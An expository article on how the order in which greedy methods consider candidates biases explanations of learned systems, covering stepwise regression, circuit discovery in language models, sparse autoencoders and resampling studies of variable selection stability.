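# How order of discovery biases greedy explanations of learned systems

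## Greedy explanations and the ways order can enter them

A learned system is a model whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules a person wrote. Examples range from a regression with four inputs to a language model with billions of weights. People usually try to explain such a system's behaviour with a short list of parts. These may be the input variables that matter most to a prediction, the internal components that carry out a task, or a few tendencies described in plain language, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Anything that could go on the list is called a candidate.

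Many methods for drawing up these lists are greedy. At each step, a greedy method accepts the remaining candidate with the best score and keeps it, without planning ahead. The finished list can therefore depend on which candidates came first. An order effect is a difference in the final explanation, or in the credit assigned to its parts, caused by the order in which the method considered or accepted the candidates.

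### Why the search is greedy

Greedy search is used mostly because trying every combination requires too many scores. Finding the best five of 50 candidates exhaustively means scoring 2,118,760 sets. A greedy search scores 50 candidates for the first place, 49 for the second and so on down to 46, for a total of 240 scores. If the length of the list isn't fixed, M candidates form 2^M − 1 possible sets, and *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (Verleysen, Rossi and François, 2009) points out that testing them all is usually impossible even when a single score is quick to compute.

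Better software can now find the best subset among more variables, but there is still a limit. For years, statisticians believed that nobody could do this with more than 30-odd variables, according to Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*. Modern solvers can handle hundreds of variables and sometimes thousands. But the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and a neural network has far more candidates. GPT-2 Small, a small language model by current standards, has about 32,000 connections between its main components.

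### An example: who owes what on a credit card

*Model Search Methods*, a set of course notes from Durham University, uses data on credit-card holders. A linear regression predicts each person's average card debt as a weighted sum of variables chosen from ten candidates: age, number of cards, years of education, income, credit limit, credit rating, gender, student status, marital status and ethnicity.

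Two quantities are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. Credit limit and credit rating are strongly correlated because lenders extend more credit to people with better ratings. Anyone who knows a customer's rating can guess the limit quite well, so they learn little more from seeing the limit itself.

Forward selection starts with an empty list and adds the candidate that improves the fit most. In the credit-card data, that candidate is the rating. People with the same rating owe different amounts, so some of the debt remains unexplained. This remainder is the residual, the target minus the contribution of the accepted candidates. Forward selection then scores each remaining candidate by how well the part of it that the rating does not duplicate accounts for the residual. Income enters next, then student status, then credit limit.

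Backward elimination instead starts with all ten candidates and, at each step, drops the one whose removal worsens the fit least.

Exhaustive search and forward selection choose the same lists of one, two and three variables, but different lists of four. The best four are number of cards, income, student status and credit limit. Credit rating is the best single variable, but it drops out of this list because the credit limit already supplies most of the same information. Forward selection keeps the rating because it never removes a variable once it has been chosen. Verleysen and colleagues describe this rule as an assumption, and nothing guarantees that the best set contains the variable that was best alone. The two lists of four fit the data about equally well, but they would give readers different ideas of whether credit ratings matter.

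### Where the order comes from

In the credit-card example, the score sets the order, so the strongest candidate enters first. This order is not arbitrary, and the early candidates will often deserve their place. But the rating was scored when the list was empty, and the variable that scores best on an empty list may not belong on the full one.

Other procedures impose an order that has nothing to do with merit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that prunes a language model down to the connections it needs for one task. ACDC tests the connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. By default, it goes by layer and then by the index number of the attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer. These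 numbers are only labels, so two heads in the same layer could swap numbers without changing what the model computes.

The order of testing can still affect the result. Suppose two connections serve the same function, so the output changes little if either one is removed but a lot if both are. ACDC deletes the first one it tests and then keeps the other, because no substitute remains. Forward selection would instead keep the one it considered first. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which presents a rival method, describes the effect of the order on ACDC's performance as significant.

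Chance can also set the order, most simply through sampling. If two candidates are nearly tied for first place, a slightly different set of customers may change which one is chosen. Every later step then starts from a different residual, so a small change in the data can produce a large change in the list. Hastie and colleagues note that the predictions of forward selection jump when the data change just enough for a different variable to be selected.

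In neural networks, chance enters through the random seed, the number that determines the arbitrary starting values for training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained several on the same model and data, varying only the seed. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. This is not strictly an order effect, because training adjusts all the features together rather than one at a time. But when chance alone can change most of the features, a difference between two runs is weak evidence that order was responsible.

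The three sources of order can mix. For example, a score may determine which candidate enters first, while the score itself depends on the sample. The sources still need different remedies, because shuffling the labels doesn't resolve a near-tie, and an arbitrary testing sequence stays arbitrary however much data is collected.

### What order can change

Order can change which candidates appear, how much credit each of them gets, and how well the whole explanation fits. These come apart more easily than one might expect. Stanford University's *Stepwise selection methods*, another set of course notes, has an example small enough to check by hand. Take two independent quantities with the same spread, X1 and X2, and build a third from them. The target Y is a different mixture of the same two, plus noise:

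X3 = X1 + 3·X2

Y = X1 + 2·X2 + noise

Forward selection picks X3 first, because it resembles the target most closely, and then adds X1 or X2. Backward elimination starts with all three and ends with X1 and X2. The two methods produce different two-variable lists from the same data, but the lists fit equally well because any two of the three variables determine the remaining one. For the same reason, X1 and X2 are exactly tied for second place in forward selection, and only a convention, such as column order, can break the tie.

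The order in which variables enter can change how much credit each one gets, even when the final list is the same. Suppose the list is X2 and X3, and each variable is credited with the improvement it brings on entering. If X3 enters first, it accounts for 98% of the variation that is not noise, which leaves 2% for X2. If X2 enters first, it gets 80% and X3 gets 20%. A variable's weight also depends on which other variables are in the regression. X2 has a weight of +2 alongside X1 but −1 alongside X3, since X1 + 2·X2 equals X3 − X2. An analyst who reads meaning into the sign would draw opposite conclusions about X2 from two regressions that make identical predictions.

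Greedy selection can also worsen the fit. *Submodularity in Statistics* (Johnson, Stine and Foster, 2015) reproduces a four-row dataset from the statistician Alan Miller. The target Y is −2, −1, 1 and 2 in row order. X1 is 1000 in the first and last rows and −1000 in the middle two. X2 is always within two units of X1, and X1 − X2 equals Y exactly. X3 equals Y in the middle two rows and is zero in the others.

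On their own, however, X1 and X2 have almost no correlation with Y, because each is dominated by a large variation that only the other cancels. Forward selection takes X3 first because its correlation with Y is 0.447, which accounts for a fifth of the variation in Y. At the next step neither X1 nor X2 appears to help, so a search that stops when no variable helps will miss the perfect explanation that X1 and X2 provide together.

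Johnson and colleagues give a condition that rules out traps of this kind. The condition, called submodularity, is that adding one candidate to the list never increases another's contribution. When it holds, a greedy list of k variables explains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the variation that the best list of k variables explains. This is a worst-case bound, and typical results are much better. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, forward selection and exhaustive search predicted about equally well across the whole range of noise levels and correlations tested.

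This is reassuring for anyone who only wants predictions, but it is a problem for explanation, because a good fit doesn't show that a different order would have produced the same list. Something similar seems to hold for sparse autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the useful signal, while the others have little effect individually. Checking the fit would therefore reveal little of the change in features between seeds.

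### What would count as an answer

The question is whether an early choice keeps correlated alternatives out of an explanation, how large the effect is, and when it does no harm. The next section describes crowding out, the mechanism by which an accepted candidate lowers a correlated candidate's score so much that the search never accepts it. The published results of a greedy search are rarely enough to answer the question, since they usually consist of one list. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of the standard workflow for finding circuits, the pruned sub-networks that ACDC and its successors produce. The workflow returns a single circuit, on the unstated hypothesis that a single mechanism performs the task.

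The cleanest test for order effects changes only the order. The experimenter shuffles the testing sequence or forces the runner-up to be chosen first, while keeping the data, candidates, scoring rule and stopping rule fixed. Any difference in the explanation's parts, the credit they receive or the fit is an order effect. Drawing a new sample is a weaker test because it changes the data as well as the order.

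Another test is to exclude the first candidate found and search again. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, did this for molecular signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity predicts a disease. Their algorithm finds one signature, deletes some of its genes from the data, repeats the search, and accepts the new signature only if it predicts as well as the original. On simulated data with 72 equally good signatures, it found all 72. A cruder method, which deletes every gene found so far before searching again, found only one. The remaining signatures all shared a variable that the cruder method had already deleted, so the exclusion has to be selective.

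If the fit drops when the search is rerun with an early candidate forbidden, that candidate supplied something no other could, and choosing it early did not bias the explanation. If the fit holds, the original list left out an alternative. Order may not have caused that omission, because the learned system may contain several mechanisms that perform the same function. Any short list would then omit some of them, and order would only determine which ones.

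In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a case of this in GPT-2. The task was to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. After finding one sub-network that could do it, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its connections. The two sub-networks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96 of them, an overlap of 4.1%, and both got every example right. Their search method adjusts all the connections jointly, so a greedy sequence cannot have produced the duplication.

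Small samples can also make different explanations look equally good, and Statnikov and Aliferis separated this effect from real equivalence. They ran their algorithm on increasingly large samples of simulated data that mimicked real gene measurements. The number of equally predictive signatures fell at first, as expected if some were due to chance. From about 4,500 samples onwards, it stopped falling and stayed between 160 and 644. They also constructed a case with three genes in which A and C together predict a disease exactly as well as B and C do, however much data one collects. Only A and C are directly linked to the disease in the underlying pathway, so a method that happens to report B and C leads a biologist to study the wrong gene.

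## How an early choice shuts out correlated alternatives

In forward selection, crowding out begins at the second step, once the list holds a candidate that the others can overlap with.

Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, give a description of the procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Choose the candidate with the largest correlation with the target, ignoring the sign, and regress the target on it.
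2. Take the residual as the new target.
3. Subtract from every other candidate the part that the chosen one predicts.
4. Repeat with what is left, until the list is long enough or no candidate helps.

They call this an aggressive way to fit a model because the second round may eliminate useful predictors that happen to be correlated with the first choice.

### What is left for the second candidate

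For two candidates, x1 and x2, a short formula gives the size of the effect. The target y and both candidates are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The candidates' correlations with the target are r_y1 and r_y2, and their correlation with each other is r_12. R² is the share of the target's variance that a regression explains.

Suppose x1 enters first. The regression gives it a weight of r_y1 and an R² of r_y1², and leaves the residual y − r_y1·x1. The part of x2 that x1 does not duplicate is

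u = x2 − r_12·x1

and this part has a variance of 1 − r_12². Only u can improve the fit, since x1 has already explained everything it can. The covariance of u with the residual is r_y2 − r_12·r_y1. A regression on a single variable explains the squared covariance divided by that variable's variance, so adding x2 raises R² by

gain = (r_y2 − r_12·r_y1)² / (1 − r_12²)

The product r_12·r_y1 is the correlation x2 would have with the target if the two were related only through x2's overlap with x1. The numerator therefore measures how far x2's actual correlation with the target departs from that value. The denominator is the share of x2 that does not overlap with x1, and dividing by it keeps that part from being undervalued when it is small.

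In an invented example, two candidates, such as a credit rating and a credit limit, have r_y1 = 0.60, r_y2 = 0.58 and r_12 = 0.90. Alone, x2 explains 0.58² = 0.336 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.360 that x1 explains. After x1, it adds only (0.58 − 0.54)² / 0.19 = 0.008. If x2 goes first, it explains 0.336 and x1 adds 0.032. The total is 0.368 in both orders, so the order changes how the explained variance is divided between the two variables but not the fit.

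Most searches have a stopping rule, which can exclude a variable that has lost credit to an earlier choice. A common rule admits a variable only if its t statistic is above about 2, which keeps the risk of admitting a useless variable to about 5% in a single test. With 100 observations, t² for x2 is the gain times 97, divided by the unexplained share of 0.632. That makes t about 1.1, so the search leaves x2 out and reports x1 alone. If x2 is forced in first, the t statistic for x1 is 2.2, so the search adds x1 and reports both.

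The table shows how the gain shrinks as the two candidates overlap more, with their correlations with the target held at 0.60 and 0.58.

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | x2 adds after x1 | x1 adds after x2 | Total R² | t for x2 after x1, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.360 | 0.696 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.465 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.410 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.388 | 2.1 |
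| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.368 | 1.1 |

Whether a correlated candidate gets in depends on the sample size, the threshold and how closely its correlation with the target matches the value implied by its overlap with the variable already chosen. At 100 observations, x2 passes at a correlation of 0.8 and fails at 0.9. With 300 observations and the same correlations, it would just pass at 0.9 too. Weisberg (2004), in *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al*, criticizes greedy methods on the grounds that once a variable is in, any predictor highly correlated with it will never enter, which is too strong as a general rule.

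Stricter thresholds make crowding out more likely. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) uses forward selection to find which prompt components affect a language model's performance. The method admits a component only if it passes a Bonferroni-corrected test, which becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. With 20 candidates, such a correction would raise the threshold for t from about 2.0 to about 3.1, and x2 in the table would fail at a correlation of 0.7. The method also considers a combination of components only if every smaller combination within it is already on the list, so a component that fails on its own rules out every combination that includes it. An experimenter who writes the prompts can avoid most of the crowding out by switching the components on and off independently, which makes them almost uncorrelated. The method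 would still miss a pair of components that matters only in combination.

### A small gain can hide a large weight

When both candidates are in the regression, x1 has a weight of 0.41 and x2 has a weight of 0.21. If that regression describes how the system really works, x2 has about half the influence of x1, even though it adds only 0.008.

With x2 left out, the weight of x1 rises to 0.60. Johnson and colleagues split such a weight into a direct part, here 0.41, and an indirect part, here 0.90 × 0.21 = 0.19. The indirect part is the influence of x2 credited to x1 because the two usually move together. This doesn't harm predictions as long as they keep doing so. But if someone changes x1 alone, the target will move by 0.41 per unit rather than 0.60.

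Weisberg gives a medical example of this problem. Efron and colleagues had ten measurements on each of 442 diabetes patients and wanted to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Two of the blood measurements, S3 and S4, were strongly correlated. Least angle regression, a less greedy relative of forward selection, chose S3 and left out S4. Weisberg asks what would happen if a therapy could change S4 without affecting S3. The two would then be nearly uncorrelated in future patients, and the method could easily select different variables, even though the disease would arguably depend on the measurements exactly as before. The selected variables therefore partly reflect how the inputs happened to vary together in the data. This is a serious limitation when explaining a learned system, because the aim is usually to describe the system and not its inputs.

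### Scores that ignore the overlap

Some greedy methods skip step 3 above, which makes crowding out worse. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes forward selection as choosing whichever candidate is most correlated with the current residual, without adjusting the candidates. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, call this rule orthogonal matching pursuit and note that the literature uses the names inconsistently. Readers therefore can't tell which rule the software applied just from a report that an analyst "used forward selection".

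The two rules have the same numerator because the residual is uncorrelated with x1, so subtracting x1 from x2 doesn't change x2's covariance with the residual. The simpler rule differs in the denominator. It leaves out the division by 1 − r_12², so in the example it would score x2 as if it added 0.0016 instead of 0.0084. An overlapping candidate scores low under the simpler rule both because x1 has already explained the shared part and because the rule measures the small new part against the size of the whole variable.

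*Forward Regression via Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization for Ultra-High Dimensional Linear Models* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the simpler rule picks the wrong variable. The target is a weighted sum of x1 and x2, plus noise. A third variable, x3, is not in the sum but is correlated with both. Setting the example's free parameter to 0.1 makes the correlation between x1 and x2 0.995. Both rules choose x1 first. At the second step, the simpler rule scores x2 at 0.010 and x3 at 0.057, so it chooses x3. The rule with the proper denominator scores them at 0.100 and 0.070, so it chooses x2.

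### Two searches can agree on a worse list

So far, the order has changed the credit and the names but has had little effect on the fit. It can also worsen the fit, because forward selection never removes a candidate it has chosen. *Solving the Best Subset Selection Problem via Suboptimal Algorithms* (2025) calls this restriction the nesting effect. When forward selection chooses five of 50 candidates, its first choice alone rules out nine-tenths of the possible lists.

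An obvious check is to run backward elimination as well, but agreement between the two methods does not guarantee the best selection. In 1962 the statistician H. C. Hamaker asked whether, if both methods put the variables in the same sequence, each list they produce is the best of its size. Oosterhoff showed in *On the selection of independent variables in a regression equation* (1963) that it need not be.

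Oosterhoff's second example has four variables and ten observations. The table gives the share of the target's variation that each variable explains alone, and the share it adds once x1 is on the list.

| Variable | Alone | After x1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.658 | – |
| x4 | 0.547 | 0.198 |
| x3 | 0.359 | 0.050 |
| x2 | 0.248 | 0.248 |

Forward selection takes x1 first. This lowers x4's score by almost two-thirds and x3's by even more, because both are correlated with x1. The weakest variable, x2, is uncorrelated with x1, so its score doesn't change and it now ranks first among the remaining variables. Forward selection therefore adds x2, and the pair explains 0.9055. Backward elimination drops x4, then x3, and ends with the same pair. But the best pair is x3 and x4, which explains 0.9134.

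Forcing a different first choice shows that the order is responsible. If the runner-up, x4, goes first, x3 adds 0.367, more than either of the others, and the search finds the best pair, x3 and x4. Correcting the list afterwards is harder, because replacing only one of x1 and x2 always makes the fit worse. No pair containing exactly one of them explains more than 0.856, so a search that tries single swaps would keep both.

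The loss of fit here is less than 0.01, but Oosterhoff proved that it can be much larger. With eight or more variables, and for any list length from two variables up to two fewer than the total, there are datasets in which both methods choose variables in the same order and most other lists of the same length fit better. With ten variables and lists of three, at least 98 of the 120 possible lists can fit better than the one both methods choose.

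In the theorem's construction, the first three variables are uncorrelated, and each accounts for a modest share of the target. The other seven are approximately mixtures of the same two components in different proportions, and one of those components is nearly the target itself. Separating the components takes two of these mixtures, and any two will do, so every list with at least two of the seven fits better than the first three variables do. Of these lists, 63 contain exactly two of the seven and 35 contain three, for a total of 98.

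Oosterhoff gives a numerical case in which the chosen three explain 0.744, while every pair from the other seven explains between 0.970 and 0.990. In a worse case, both methods choose a pair that explains 0.232, although x9 and x10 together explain 0.983. Either method would need eight or nine variables to fit the data as well as x9 and x10 do. This failure also depends on a small difference at the first step, where x1 explains 0.117 on its own and x9 explains 0.105. If x9 were forced in first, x10 would add 0.878 at the next step.

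These datasets are artificial, so they show what can happen but not how often. Oosterhoff suggests one warning sign, a group of strongly intercorrelated variables that enters only late in the sequence.

Disagreement between forward selection and backward elimination is not a reliable sign of error either. Landy (2017), in *Stepwise regression for unsupervised learning*, studied a version of the problem with no target, where the aim is to find a few features that predict all the others. When the features are only weakly correlated, the two methods rank them in exactly opposite orders. Forward selection first adds the feature that best predicts the rest, while backward elimination first removes the feature that the rest predict best. Because correlation is symmetric, these are the same feature, so the methods disagree even though both are working correctly.

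### Candidates that look useless until their partner arrives

In the formula for the gain, overlap can increase what a candidate adds as well as reduce it. With r_y1 at 0.60 and r_12 at 0.90, the gain from x2 is zero when its correlation with the target is 0.54, even though x2 alone would explain 29% of the variance. As that correlation falls below 0.54, the gain rises again. At 0.30, x2 explains 9.0% of the variance alone but adds 30.3% after x1. Statisticians call this suppression. Accounting for one variable makes another more useful because it removes variation unrelated to the target.

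Rearranging the formula gives the boundary between the two cases. If both candidates have positive correlations with the target, each adds less after the other than it does alone as long as r_12 is between 0 and

2·r_y1·r_y2 / (r_y1² + r_y2²)

Outside that range, each candidate adds more alongside the other than it would alone. If their correlations have opposite signs, the same rule applies after multiplying one candidate by −1. For correlations of 0.60 and 0.58, the upper limit is 0.999, so the two compete at practically any positive overlap. For 0.60 and 0.30, the limit is 0.8. Crowding out is therefore mainly a danger when candidates are about equally good, which is also when the choice between them depends least on merit.

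Suppression produces the opposite failure. A misleading variable enters first, and the true explanation then looks useless. In Alan Miller's four-row dataset, described earlier, the target is exactly X1 − X2, but Johnson and colleagues report that after X3 enters, the correlations of X1 and X2 with what remains of the target are 0 and −0.0014.

The formula shows how a greedy search can miss two variables that together explain the target perfectly. X1 has zero correlation with the target, and X2 has a correlation of −0.0016, so X2 alone explains 0.0000025 of the variation. But X1 and X2 are so nearly identical that 1 − r_12² is also 0.0000025. Once X1 is on the list, the gain from adding X2 is therefore 0.0000025 / 0.0000025 = 1, which is all of the variation.

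The search misses X1 and X2 mainly because it scores candidates one at a time; they looked just as useless before X3 entered. If either were forced onto an empty list, the other would then score well. Backward elimination also succeeds here, because it starts with both and can remove X3 without weakening the explanation. Johnson and colleagues extend the example to any number of variables. Each variable contains part of the target and a large amount of noise, and the noise cancels only when all of them are present. The full list explains the target completely, but any smaller list explains almost nothing, so no procedure that requires each added variable to bring a clear improvement will find the full list.

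Oosterhoff's large failures work the same way. In the ten-variable case with 98 better lists, x9 has a correlation of −0.001 with the target, but x9 and x4 together explain 0.989. An early choice can therefore keep out a good explanation in two ways. It may already account for what a similar candidate would explain, or it may fill a place on the list while a pair of variables that are useful only together goes unnoticed.

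### What diminishing returns guarantee

The usual reply to such examples is that they are rare, and that greedy search provably does well when they are absent. The proof depends on submodularity, the condition of diminishing returns under which adding one candidate never increases another's contribution. Let f(A) be the fit of a list A. Then f is submodular if

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

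whenever B contains everything in A and i is in neither. For R² this amounts to the absence of suppression.

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the guarantee mentioned earlier, that the greedy list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best fit. Suppose the best list has k candidates. At any stage, adding all k of them to the greedy list would raise its fit to at least that of the best list. Under diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap between the two lists' fits. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains. This is about 30% for a list of three and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, for long lists.

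Real data usually violate the condition somewhere, so Das and Kempe defined the submodularity ratio, γ, to measure how badly. It is the sum of the candidates' separate gains divided by their joint gain, minimized over all the relevant sets. If γ is at least 1, the fit is submodular. If it is lower, each greedy step closes at least γ/k of the gap, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ). *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications* (Das and Kempe, 2018) extends the result to scores other than R².

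The ratio clearly separates the examples above. For Miller's pair, the separate gains add up to 0.0000025 and the joint gain is 1, so the guarantee is almost zero. For x9 and x10 in Oosterhoff's case, the separate gains add up to 0.18 and the joint gain is 0.98, so γ is at most 0.19 and the guarantee is at most 17% of the best fit. The greedy pair reached 24%.

A high ratio also limits how much a search can miss by stopping early. Johnson and colleagues consider a search that ends because its two remaining candidates both have t statistics just below 2. If γ is above 0.8, neither t statistic can exceed 3.46 when both candidates are in the regression, or 2.44 if the information is evenly split. This rules out a pair as well hidden as Miller's.

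Computing γ exactly means checking a huge number of sets. Das and Kempe prove that γ is never smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the candidates' correlation matrix, which is close to zero whenever some candidates nearly duplicate others. This bound is easy to compute but often far too pessimistic, because it does not depend on the target. For two candidates with a correlation of 0.90, the eigenvalue is 0.1, and the resulting guarantee is less than 10% of the best fit. Yet the candidates in the first example are redundant, and either one alone explains over 90% of what the two explain together. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) argues that also using the score's curvature can tighten such bounds.

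Das and Kempe also compared forward selection with exhaustive search on two real datasets. One had 15 features for predicting Boston house prices, and the other had 29 development indicators for predicting life expectancy in 65 countries. Both contained pairs of highly correlated variables. Forward selection was optimal or nearly optimal for every list size from two to eight variables, although γ was mostly below 0.4, which guarantees only about 33% of the best possible fit. When they ignored sets that could raise the fit by no more than a fifth, γ rose to at least 0.8, so the violations of diminishing returns were mostly among sets that could improve the fit only a little.

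That is good evidence that severe failures like Oosterhoff's are uncommon in ordinary regression data, though there were only two datasets, and they had to be small enough to search exhaustively. Proofs for some special cases support the same conclusion. Landy cites results showing that backward elimination finds the best list if that list predicts the target closely enough, and that forward selection finds an exact explanation if that explanation is short enough, subject to conditions on how much the candidates overlap.

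### Why a good fit does not settle the names

All these guarantees apply to the list's score and do not limit how much its contents can differ from those of the best list. In the first example, if the list has room for only one of x1 and x2, x1 explains 0.360 and x2 explains 0.336, or 93% as much, so either choice satisfies a guarantee of 63% or even 90%. In Oosterhoff's four-variable example, the greedy pair achieves 99% of the best fit but shares no variable with the best pair.

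Even a search guaranteed to reach 100% of the best possible fit would identify the right variables only if a single list achieved that fit. When two candidates are exact substitutes, two lists achieve it, and the search has to pick one arbitrarily. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, derive a guarantee that depends on how many candidates the greedy and optimal lists share. This overlap would not have to be a separate quantity in their result if a good fit already implied it.

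The guarantee on fit is strongest where the list is least reliable about which candidates the system uses. Johnson and colleagues found that γ can exceed 1 for a pair of candidates, which raises the guarantee above the usual 63%, when the two are highly correlated and have similar relationships with the target. They explain that selection is easier in this case because the data are redundant. It is easier only in the sense that either candidate gives nearly the same fit, which also makes this the hardest case for an analyst who wants to know which of the two the system relies on.

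Whether crowding out matters depends on what the list is for. Landy observes that when features form clusters of near-duplicates, greedy methods tend to keep one representative of each, and treats this as a strength. In a test on 200 health-care stocks, Landy used forward selection to find a small portfolio that would track the rest, and the first 50 stocks captured 68% of the variance. A fund manager has no use for two stocks that always move together, so this task requires crowding out. But the same list would mislead someone who assumed that a missing stock had little connection with the market.

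An entry in an explanation is therefore often better read as standing for a cluster of candidates than as a finding about one of them. Choosing among the candidates requires information that the correlations do not contain, such as the fact that a drug acts on S4 and not on S3. Weisberg doubts that any automatic method can solve this problem, because such methods do not consider the context.

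## What the statistics of stepwise regression show

The examples so far kept the data fixed and changed the order. In practice the order usually depends on the data, and it may change with a new sample from the same population. In the invented pair used earlier, x1 and x2 have correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the target and 0.90 with each other. In samples of 100, the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.036, by the usual large-sample formula for two correlations that share a variable. So x2 has the higher correlation in roughly 29% of samples, and forward selection then identifies x2 as the cause instead of x1. The fit hardly changes, because either variable alone explains about a third of the variance.

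In these samples, the search usually selects only x2. In the earlier example, it added x1 after x2 was forced in first, but x1 adds less in samples where the search picks x2 first without forcing. By a similar approximation, a search with a threshold of 2 reports both variables in only about 1% of samples, although both influence the target.

Stepwise regression selects the weaker variable first less often as the sample grows, but the rate falls slowly. It is 17% with 300 observations, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with about 1,700.

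Overlap between the two variables makes their order more stable. If their correlation with each other were only 0.5, x2 would come first in about 40% of samples of size 100, because their measured correlations with the target would vary more independently. The order would hardly matter, though, because the second variable would almost always pass the threshold too. Near-ties make the order change from sample to sample, while overlap causes the second variable to be left out. Most studies of stepwise regression count how often the list of selected variables changes, which doesn't separate these two effects.

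### Counting how often a variable gets in

The standard measure is the inclusion frequency, the share of resampled datasets in which a method selects a given variable. De Bin, Janitza and colleagues, in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression*, describe it as a way to study a model's stability, meaning its resistance to small changes in the data. Analysts rarely have fresh samples, so they draw new ones from their existing data. A bootstrap sample has as many rows as the original dataset but is drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. A subsample has fewer rows and never repeats one. The analyst reruns the whole selection on each new dataset and counts how often each variable is selected.

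The count is a rough estimate. When a single sample of 100 containing x1 and x2 is bootstrapped, the resamples scatter around that sample's gap between the two correlations, not the true gap. For about two-thirds of such samples, the reported share of resamples in which x2 came first would lie between 6% and 67%, while the true figure is 29%.

In *Automated variable selection methods for logistic regression produced unstable models for predicting acute myocardial infarction mortality*, Austin and Tu (2004) analyzed records of 4,911 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, using 29 candidate predictors of death within 30 days. Backward elimination on 1,000 bootstrap samples produced 940 different models. Only three variables appeared in all of them, and more than half of the candidates were selected in fewer than half of the samples. Forward selection gave similar results.

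The figure of 940 makes the selection look less stable than it is. Twenty-nine candidate variables allow about 537 million models, and swapping one weak predictor for another counts as a new model even if nothing of medical interest has changed. The three variables that never dropped out are a stable finding. In *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020) simulated data for which they knew the right answer and found that the bootstrap also exaggerates instability.

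Wallisch and colleagues simulated datasets with 17 candidate variables, eight of which had a real effect. Some of the variables were strongly correlated, and the true model explained 47% of the variation in the outcome. The researchers ran backward elimination on 1,000 datasets of each size, with a lenient threshold that keeps a useless variable about 15.7% of the time. They then checked how well resampling a single dataset could estimate the chance of selecting exactly the eight real variables.

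| | 150 observations | 300 observations | 750 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of selecting exactly the real variables | 3.3% | 9.9% | 18.8% |
| Average estimate from bootstrap samples | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Average estimate from subsamples of half the data | 0.4% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| Average estimate from subsamples of 80% of the data | 1.5% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

With 750 observations, the bootstrap underestimates the success rate by a factor of almost eight. Bootstrap samples repeat some rows, and the test counts each copy as new evidence, so chance associations pass too often. Austin and Tu's 940 models therefore probably overstate how much the list of selected variables would vary across 1,000 new groups of patients. Subsampling avoids the repetition, and Wallisch and colleagues recommend subsamples of half the data for estimating inclusion frequencies.

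Even so, the true rates in the first row are low. At the largest of these sample sizes, most of the failures occur because the threshold lets in noise variables, not because the search is greedy. Nine of the 17 candidates are noise. If each gets in 15.7% of the time, roughly independently, the chance that all nine stay out is 0.843 to the ninth power, or about 21%. More data can't raise this limit if the threshold stays the same, and 18.8% is already close to it. With 150 observations, the rate is much further below the limit, so the search must also be failing in other ways, such as missing real variables whose effects are too weak to detect in a small sample.

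### Two risk factors competing for one place

The clearest evidence on correlated alternatives comes from the same work. Wallisch and colleagues analysed health-screening records of 4,769 Austrian men, 232 of whom had a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event during the study. Backward elimination kept seven of the twelve candidate risk factors. The researchers then repeated the selection on 1,000 subsamples, each containing half the men.

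Age was selected in every subsample, and blood-pressure medication and smoking were each selected in more than 98%. Diabetes was selected in 39.0% and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in 32.3%. The published list would have included diabetes and left out triglycerides. The two appeared together in only 5.5% of subsamples, compared with the 12.6% expected if their selections had been independent.

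Wallisch and colleagues describe the two variables as competing for selection and call the preference for diabetes arbitrary. The other figures support this, since at least one of the two was selected in 65.8% of subsamples and exactly one in 60.3%. Each looks like a doubtful risk factor on its own because most subsamples leave it out, but together they look like a single, fairly dependable risk factor that either variable can represent.

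Backward elimination can produce this pattern without adding a variable. While two correlated variables are both in the regression, they split the credit for what they have in common, so both look weak. The search drops the weaker one, and the remaining one gets all the shared credit and looks stronger at the next test. In the full dataset, the weight on diabetes was 0.326 with all candidates present and 0.374 in the final model. By then the search had removed triglycerides and four other variables, so the loss of triglycerides may not account for the whole increase.

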